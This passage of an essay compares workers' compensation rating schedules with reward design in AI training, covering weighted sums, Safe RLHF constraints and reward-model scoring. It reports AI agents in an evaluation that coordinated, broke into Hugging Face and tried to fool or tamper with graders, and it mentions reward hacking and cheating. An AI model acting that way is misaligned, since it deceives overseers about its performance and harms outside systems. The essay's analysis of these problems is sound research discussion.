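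Ontario kept both awards when it rewrote its law for injuries from 1998 onward, but it cut the earnings award from 90% of the loss to 85%. The government was trying to reduce the compensation fund's large unfunded liability and did not make the cut because it objected to separate awards. One advantage of keeping the awards separate was that the province could make its earnings benefit less generous without changing the payment for a lost hand.

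American veterans did not get a similar split. In *A 21st Century System for Evaluating Veterans for Disability Benefits* (2007), an Institute of Medicine committee recommended that the VA compensate veterans for lost ability to work, lost ability to take part in ordinary life, and lost quality of life. It said the VA should first develop a way to measure quality of life and find out how far existing ratings already covered it. Otherwise the VA might pay a veteran with depression twice for the same suffering.

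*Honoring the Call to Duty* proposed raising veterans' compensation by up to 25% without waiting for that research. Congress did not adopt the increase, which would have committed the government to a large permanent expense before anyone had shown how to measure the loss. The VA still pays most veterans according to one combined rating.

### One assessment for every benefit

New South Wales has moved in the opposite direction. The Personal Injury Commission's *Understanding personal injury disputes under the new workers compensation legislation* explains that most workers now get one "principal assessment" for all the injuries from an incident, physical or psychological. The resulting percentage applies to weekly payments, medical expenses, lump sums and claims against the employer. For a new psychological injury, treatment ends 12 months after weekly payments stop unless the worker is rated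 at least 31%.

A single assessment means fewer examinations and prevents an insurer from accepting a rating for a lump sum while disputing it for weekly payments. But a worker may agree to a rating before its full consequences are clear. An assessment from before July 2026 can become the principal one. For example, 19% was enough for a lump sum under the old thresholds, so a worker who accepted that rating in 2025 had little reason to pay to dispute it for two more percentage points. Without those points, the worker's weekly payments will stop at week 260. The commission tells workers to get legal advice before the examination.

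The state had not yet set up its panel of trained assessors when the commission wrote this guidance. Until it does, the worker and the employer each still arrange an examination, so the process can begin with two competing assessments even though the law treats it as a single assessment.

NSW and Ontario differ most for someone whose impairment and lost earnings don't match, such as the worker described earlier who has mild impairment in five areas of life but can't work. Two separate awards like Ontario's would give that worker a small lump sum and a large earnings benefit. In NSW, the same worker rates at most 10%, gets no lump sum, and loses weekly payments after 130 weeks.

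### The scalar reward debate

AI researchers have also disagreed about whether one number is enough. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing a scalar reward, meaning a single number, could account for all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They recognized that an agent may have several aims, but argued that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They thought methods that keep several rewards separate solve special cases, and that researchers should prefer a general solution.

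Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a scalar reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with a single entry. They also argued that separate rewards make it easier to change an agent's goals. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adapt almost at once when its designers give safety more weight, whereas one that has seen only the total has to learn again. They considered it unacceptably risky to build a very capable system around a single reward, even if it works.

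Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet animals have separate drives for food, water, company and relief from pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that no single reward signal could combine the two. That goes too far, because a single score could represent an animal's choice to ignore its hunger while it escapes from a predator, if the weight on hunger changed with the circumstances. The biology is better evidence that separate signals are useful than that they are necessary.

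### A balanced option that no weighted sum selects

Their mathematical objection is stronger. Suppose a pharmacy chain is choosing among three versions of a model that answers customers' questions, and testers have scored each version from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and from 0 to 10 on safety.

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Score with 70% weight on helpfulness | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% weight on safety |
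|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a weight of w on helpfulness, the two extreme versions score 10w and 10(1 − w), and the cautious version scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme versions always scores 5 or more. The cautious version therefore never scores highest, whatever the weights, although many people would consider it the only usable one.

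A different rule can select the cautious version. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe the generalized Gini function, which researchers have used to balance the interests of several people. It sorts the scores and puts the largest weight on the lowest. With 70% of the weight on a version's lower score and 30% on its higher one, both extreme versions get 3 and the cautious version gets 4. The cautious version wins whenever the weight on the lower score is above 60%.

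But the Gini result is also a single number. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, not against using a single number, and Silver and his coauthors could accept it by choosing a better formula. Keeping the scores separate doesn't avoid the choice, because if one version is more helpful and another is safer, the scores don't determine which is better overall. Vamplew and colleagues accept this point in their 2024 paper. Designers either supply a function that turns the list of scores into one number or let the people affected pick a version and make the trade-off themselves.

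A random mixture of the two extreme versions scores better on average than the cautious version. If the pharmacy sent half its customers to each extreme version, it would average 5 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, so someone who still prefers weighted sums could argue that the mixture is better. But half the customers would get dangerous answers and the other half would get no help. Preferring the cautious version makes sense if the pharmacy cares about what happens in each conversation.

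Rules other than weighted sums are also harder to use in training, because developers can't always apply them one step at a time. Suppose a model gives a dose in one message, scoring 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the necessary warning in the next, scoring 0 and 10. If only the lower score counts, each message gets 0, so the conversation gets 0. But if developers add up the messages first, the conversation has 10 on both measures, and the same rule gives it 10. A weighted sum gives the same result either way.

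If designers know the right formula and it will never change, they can train directly on its result and gain little from keeping the scores apart. Separate scores are more useful when people disagree about the formula or expect to revise it.

### Letting people choose from a set

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for that situation. Its example is a robot that handles objects. Any operator can tell whether the robot picked something up, but only an expert can judge whether its grip is stable or will cause wear over time. Pooling all the teachers' choices in one reward model could dilute the experts' judgments, so LEMUR fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices. It then trains many versions of the robot's behavior, each weighting the teachers differently, and the people affected choose among these versions.

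The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft, running and closing a drawer. Of the methods they compared, LEMUR came closest overall to agents trained on the true rewards, judged on both objectives together. But LEMUR trains every version on a weighted sum, so a balanced option like the cautious pharmacy model would not be one of its targets, however many versions it trained.

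According to the 2024 paper, most methods with separate rewards work efficiently for only two to four objectives, but a language model that had to respect ten basic human values would need ten. Some researchers have found ways around this limit. One group tuned a language model on 19 qualities, including honesty, verbosity and safety. Another trained a separate copy of a model for each objective, then blended the copies' internal weights in whatever proportions a user wanted.

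Letting users choose is reasonable for verbosity but a poor way to handle danger, because someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the least safe version available.

### A limit on average harm

Developers can exclude such choices with a constraint, a limit that a model must meet whatever it gains on other scores. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. They asked judges separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and trained one model on each set of judgments. The first produces a reward, R, and the second a cost, C. The judges also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. The cost therefore has a meaningful zero, unlike an ordinary Bradley–Terry score.

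The training goal was to

maximize average R, subject to average C ≤ 0.

The algorithm does this by training the language model on R − λC, where the multiplier λ is a weight that can't be negative. It raises λ while the average cost is above zero and lowers it while the average is below. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and a safe answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. If λ is 0.5, the risky answer scores 4 and the safe one 3.5, so training favors the risky one. That raises the average cost, and λ rises. Once λ reaches 1, the risky answer scores 3 and the safe one 4, so training favors the safe one.

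At any moment, R − λC is a weighted sum like the others. But developers decide how much average harm to accept, and the algorithm finds the weight λ that keeps the model within that limit. Developers no longer have to say how much helpfulness should make up for a point of harm.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small public model, and repeated the process three times. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. When the researchers used fixed weights instead, extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The experiment was an important early demonstration, but a small model from 2023 provides little evidence about how well the method would restrain a current one.

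The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets the limit. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it required an average safety score of at least 4 and otherwise maximized helpfulness. It could send 60% of customers to the version that answers everything and 40% to the one that refuses everything. Average safety would be exactly 4 and average helpfulness would be 6, above the cautious version's 4, but most customers would get dangerous answers.

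A minimum safety score of 4 in every conversation would rule out the version that answers everything, leaving the cautious version as the most helpful. But a limit on each answer is a cutoff, so training would again favor answers that barely meet it.

### Human control before finishing the task

A stricter rule puts one aim ahead of all others, no matter how much the others would gain. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

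The 2021 paper by Vamplew and colleagues cites strict priorities as something a scalar cannot represent. That is true when the more important aim varies continuously, as with the risk of death and pain. If a model either obeys a shutdown order or does not, a large enough reward for obeying ranks all outcomes correctly when they are certain. But when they are uncertain, a more useful result could still offset a small chance of disobedience, as with the 11-point penalty described earlier.

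Human control also comes in degrees. A model that works overnight without supervision, or writes a long program that few people will read, makes it slightly harder for people to know what it is doing. If every such loss of control outranked every benefit, the model could do almost no useful work. Microsoft will have to decide the largest loss of control its models may ignore, and graders will have to agree on which actions cause a larger one.

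## Where the comparison with AI training holds and where it fails

A truck driver's 17% impairment rating determines how much he is paid for an injury he already has, whereas a reward of 2.3 for a chatbot's answer changes how likely the model is to write something similar next time.

### Which errors matter

A worker rated at 5% who should have been rated at 10% loses money, and overrating another worker by the same amount does not make up for it. In AI training, random mistakes like these largely cancel out. If judges sometimes carelessly pick the worse of two answers, a reward model fitted to many thousands of choices can still learn which kind of answer they usually prefer. A consistent mistake about one kind of answer does more damage, because after training it affects every answer of that kind.

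A reward therefore has more in common with damages meant to deter. Avraham (2006), in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, discusses the argument that if court awards are right on average, companies will on average take adequate precautions, however much individual awards vary. He adds that this is more complicated in practice, since one enormous award can bankrupt a company. Workers' compensation was also partly meant to deter. According to Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, reformers hoped it would give employers more reason to prevent accidents. But a schedule that was right on average and wrong for most individuals would still fail the people it pays.

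### Rights and appeals

An injured worker who disputes a rating can hire a lawyer, see another doctor and appeal. Nobody owes a hearing to an answer that a model gives in training, because a low score doesn't wrong the answer. The legal principle that like cases should be treated alike protects people, so it applies to AI training only through the people the model later affects.

Without appeals, developers lose the help of people who find errors because they have money at stake. Howard Johnson's surgeon, for example, explained under oath why neck fusions had not improved enough to justify a 6% rating. When a reward model wrongly gives a good answer a low score, the model being trained writes fewer answers like it and nobody complains, so developers have to look for such mistakes themselves.

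### Years and training runs

California's rating schedule took effect in 2005. The appeals board took until 2009 to settle when a doctor could use a percentage from another chapter of the AMA Guides, and until 2024 to set a binding rule on adding ratings. A training algorithm, by contrast, can try thousands of answers in one run and reinforce the ones that score well.

Lawyers share tips about the doctors who rate impairments, but AI agents can share what they learn about a grader on a much larger scale and during a single test. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them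 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that many AI developers use. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. This was a test rather than a training run, and as Brennan and colleagues note, it doesn't establish how the agents acquired the behavior.

Developers can also correct mistakes faster than a legislature can. If they notice that a rubric rewards flattery, they can fix the rubric and retrain the model without having to reopen injury claims.

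### Two requests and four scores

A schedule compares injuries across people. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers to the same request, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between their scores. For a request x, adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer leaves the gaps unchanged:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant can differ for every request, and no number of comparisons within requests can determine it.

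Suppose one user asks for a wedding toast and another asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. The language model writes two answers to each request, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Score minus the request's average, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind toast | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Rude toast | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct dose | 2 | 8 | +2 |
| Dangerous dose | −2 | 4 | −2 |

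Both reward models predict that judges will prefer the kind toast 88% of the time and the correct dose 98% of the time, so they fit the judges' choices equally well. But the first model gives the dangerous dose the lowest score, while the second scores it above both toasts. The judges never compared a toast with a dose, so their choices can't show which model is right.

Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of all the items add up to zero. If developers did this separately for each request, they would be rating the average toast exactly as good as the average dosage answer. Most don't, but because one network scores every request, its scores still include some constant for each, which depends on how the network happened to generalize.

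Group-relative training, such as GRPO, subtracts the average score for the request, which cancels the constant, as in the last column. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software engineering agents, similarly compares attempts at the same task, converts the comparisons into scores that apply only to that task, and re-centers those scores because only their relative values matter later.

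Even without the subtraction, the constant would not change the average direction of training. The probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1, so a bonus that every answer receives can't make them all more likely.

A developer can therefore train a model to write kinder toasts and safer dosage answers without deciding whether a rude toast is worse than a dangerous dosage answer. Texas has to weigh back injuries against knee injuries, because its ratings determine how long workers receive benefits. If it added five points to every back rating and left knee ratings unchanged, each worker with a rated back would get 15 more weeks.

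### When unlike harms need one scale

An answer can avoid one harm but cause another. If a user asks how much painkiller to take for a hangover, the model might write a rude answer with the correct dose and a kind answer with a dangerous dose. Judges who choose between them have to weigh rudeness against danger, and their choices determine the gap between the two answers' scores.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether scores can represent a set of such choices. Convert each pair's choices into a gap, then add the gaps around any closed loop of comparisons. Every loop must come to zero. In the earlier example of three answers that no scores could fit exactly, the gaps from A to B, from B to C and back to A come to

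1.10 + 0.41 − 0.85 = 0.66.

Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are sound, though. Judges who always favor a familiar format can pass it perfectly while choosing answers they would reject if they read more carefully.

Different harms also need a common scale when someone compares scores from different requests. Under the second reward model, a filter that blocks every answer scoring below 2 would block the rude toast and let the dangerous dose through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward score can't be read as a probability and that developers need to calibrate it before using it to block unsafe answers. In the Safe RLHF experiment, judges set a common zero point by marking each answer safe or unsafe.

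Monitoring has the same problem. Under the second reward model, the average score would rise if more users asked about medicines, even if the language model had not changed. A limit on average harm needs still more calibration, because it lets a low harm score on one request offset a high score on another. That makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of harm for both requests.

Subtracting the averages still leaves differences in spread. In the table, the dosage answers lie two points from their average and the toasts one point from theirs, so training on these numbers gives about twice as much weight to the dosage answers. The dosage gap is wider only because judges agreed more about the dose, though the extra weight may look right.

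GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the better answer in each pair gets 0.71 and the worse one gets −0.71. The rude toast is then penalized as heavily as the dangerous dose. This can matter because one network writes both kinds of answer, and a change that improves toasts may make dosage answers worse. The number of requests of each kind in the training data also affects how much each harm counts, so a developer may set a ratio between rudeness and danger by choosing the data, without ever deciding what it should be.

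### Why disputed cases mislead

Appeals show how a schedule can fail but not how often it does. If both sides expect the same result, they have little reason to pay for a hearing, so cases with unclear rules or a lot of money at stake are more likely to reach a judge. Fishback and Kantor warn that court decisions are not a random sample of accidents. In a Minnesota study from 1909–10, the parties settled 78% of permanent partial disability cases and 89% of fatal ones out of court. The Irish Times (2025) reports that only 3% of Irish claims under employers' and public liability insurance ended in a court award in 2024. In the Texas records, about four-fifths of rated workers had only one rating.

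Almaraz's case is therefore good evidence that the AMA Guides can fit a truck driver badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. Published accounts of reward hacking have a similar bias, since researchers are more likely to write up a model that cheated than an uneventful training run. METR's cheating rates are more informative than a striking example because METR also counted the attempts in which models didn't cheat.

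### What schedules replaced

A schedule can have many faults and still be better than the system it replaced. *Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021) cites an estimate that no more than 15% of injured employees ever recovered damages under the old American negligence law. Fishback and Kantor combined early surveys of fatal accidents, which also counted settlements, and found that more than 40% of the families received nothing from the employer. Counting the families who got nothing, the average payment was about 56% of one year's earnings. Families who went to court could wait up to four years for a final decision.

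Fishback, in a separate history, concludes that a typical injured worker received more after the change, although non-union workers partly paid for it through lower wages. But the schedules don't account for all of this gain. In the surveys of accident causes that he and Kantor collected, employers were at fault in fewer than half of the cases, so many families had no valid claim under the old law. They gained because the new laws paid regardless of fault, and even the earliest of these laws, which had no schedules, did so.

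Juries that value an injury without a table are a better comparison for the number itself. Avraham describes a 1989 study by Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein of awards in Florida and Kansas City. They graded injuries on a nine-point severity scale, which explained about 40% of the variation in awards. More serious injuries generally led to larger awards, but those for the gravest permanent injuries ranged from about $147,000 to $18.1 million.

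Some of that range is reasonable. A 20-year-old may live with an injury 40 years longer than a 60-year-old would. The severity scale also puts deafness, a lost limb, a lost eye and a lost kidney on the same level, so a jury that awards more for deafness than for a kidney may be responding to a difference the scale omits. Participants in a discussion summarized in *Improving Jury Decisionmaking* also objected that different awards for the same type of injury need not be irrational. To show that juries treat like injuries differently, researchers first have to decide which injuries are alike, which is much the same task as writing a schedule.

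An experiment can avoid this problem by showing every jury the same injury. In *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages* (Diamond, Saks and Landsman, 1998), 1,042 adults from the Chicago area watched a video of a trial in which a plasterer blamed a building material for his lung disease. The researchers varied the strength of the case against the manufacturer and the format of the trial. An expert estimated the plasterer's lost wages at about $300,000, but nobody gave the jurors a figure for his pain.

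Diamond and colleagues report the awards of 24 six-person juries that found for the plasterer. The standard deviation was 78% of the average award for lost wages and medical costs, and 147% of the average award for pain and suffering. Jurors' backgrounds and general attitudes explained almost none of the differences in their individual awards. The drug company G.D. Searle helped pay for the research, and 24 juries is a small sample, but one would expect this contrast if people struggle to turn pain into dollars without a reference point.

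The 40% figure for juries can't be compared directly with the 2010 test of the AMA Guides. Raters in that test read identical files, while the jury figure reflects both inconsistency among jurors and real differences between victims. Schedules very probably make awards more consistent, but these studies don't show by how much.

Nor is consistency enough. Avraham points out that abolishing compensation would treat every victim alike.

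### The cost and speed of a standard process

Ireland has recent figures on cost. A state body, the Injuries Resolution Board, assesses claims without a trial, and judges adopted guidelines in 2021 that set benchmarks for awards. The Irish Times gives these averages for employers' and public liability claims settled in 2024:

| How the claim was resolved | Compensation | Legal costs |
|---|---|---|
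| Through the board | €25,484 | €694 |
| Through litigation | €25,934 | €25,055 |

Legal costs were about 3 cents per euro of compensation through the board and 97 cents through litigation. Motor injury claims settled in 2024 also took less time through the board, averaging 2.7 years compared with 5 years through litigation (Central Bank of Ireland, 2025).

Litigated claims may have been harder to resolve, and the courts had benchmarks too. In the second half of 2024, 57% of litigated motor claims were settled under the same guidelines that the board used, and the rest using an older book of award levels. The figures therefore compare two ways of applying benchmarks, and much of the saving seems to come from avoiding litigation. A published benchmark helps with that only if the parties accept the result, and according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, they accepted only 50% of the board's assessments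 in 2024.

Developers should likewise compare a reward model with the other methods available to them. Human judges often disagree too, so a reward model that repeats some of their mistakes may still be more useful than a few thousand careful human grades, provided developers notice when training starts to raise the reward model's scores without improving the outputs.

### Existing work on the connection

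Few researchers seem to have connected AI alignment with injury compensation, or with the wider problem of how institutions put unlike harms on one scale. The closest work comes from the economics of contracts and incentives. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a flawed reward with a contract that can't cover every situation. They argue that such flaws are fundamental, not just the result of poor engineering. People consider the consequences of doing what their community thinks is wrong, even when a contract doesn't mention it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need to do the same.

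Brennan and colleagues draw on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives for one measurable task can take effort away from others. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that gives fixed weights to finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct will break the rule if the task is valuable enough, as happens with other weighted sums. A hard prohibition prevents this, but it can lead to bad results if the rule is mistaken. These results come from an idealized model and experiments on small neural networks.

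Both papers help explain why a measured goal can crowd out an unmeasured one. Neither addresses how to value depression relative to a knee injury, which is the kind of problem compensation systems have the most experience with. So the evidence that this experience is useful to AI developers is mostly indirect. It consists of similar failures in both fields, such as answers and reports that satisfy a grader through their wording.

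### Which lessons carry over

The lessons from compensation differ in how much they assume about the system that uses the number.

| Experience with ratings | What the lesson requires | Where it applies in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch disability percentages bunched near benefit thresholds | A proxy under pressure | Training with a cutoff |
| California lawyers relied on the word "synergy" | A proxy under pressure | AI graders and rubrics |
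| California undervalued psychiatric injuries relative to knees | Comparison across cases | Severity labels, filters, limits on average harm |
| Kansas changed its scale but kept its 7.5% threshold | Comparison across cases | Filters and monitoring after a new scorer |
| Almaraz could argue for a different rating | Legal institutions | Appeals by people whom a filter affects |
| Pennsylvania's court rejected automatic updates from a private association | Legal institutions | Laws that adopt a company's or laboratory's standard |

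The lessons about proxies transfer most readily to AI training because they apply whenever a measure differs from what it is meant to measure and some process favors higher scores. That process could be a lawyer's search for a doctor who gives generous ratings or an algorithm's search for higher-scoring answers. The motives differ, so evidence of fraud by claimants would not be evidence of deceit by a model.

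Lessons about comparing cases apply only to some uses of a score. The mismatch between psychiatric and knee ratings closely resembles the problem with a filter that treats insults and weapons advice as equally severe, but it bears little resemblance to training that ranks two toasts. The Combined Values Chart is relevant even to that kind of training, because it combines several harms to one person into one number, just as a reward combines several faults in one answer.

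Most of the law on appeals has no use inside a training run, but it can help once a score affects people. If a filter blocks a novelist's question about poisons, the novelist can explain what the filter missed. The company could have a person review the decision, and it could require evidence about that request rather than a general complaint that the filter is too strict. California's courts require similar case-specific evidence from doctors who depart from the usual table.
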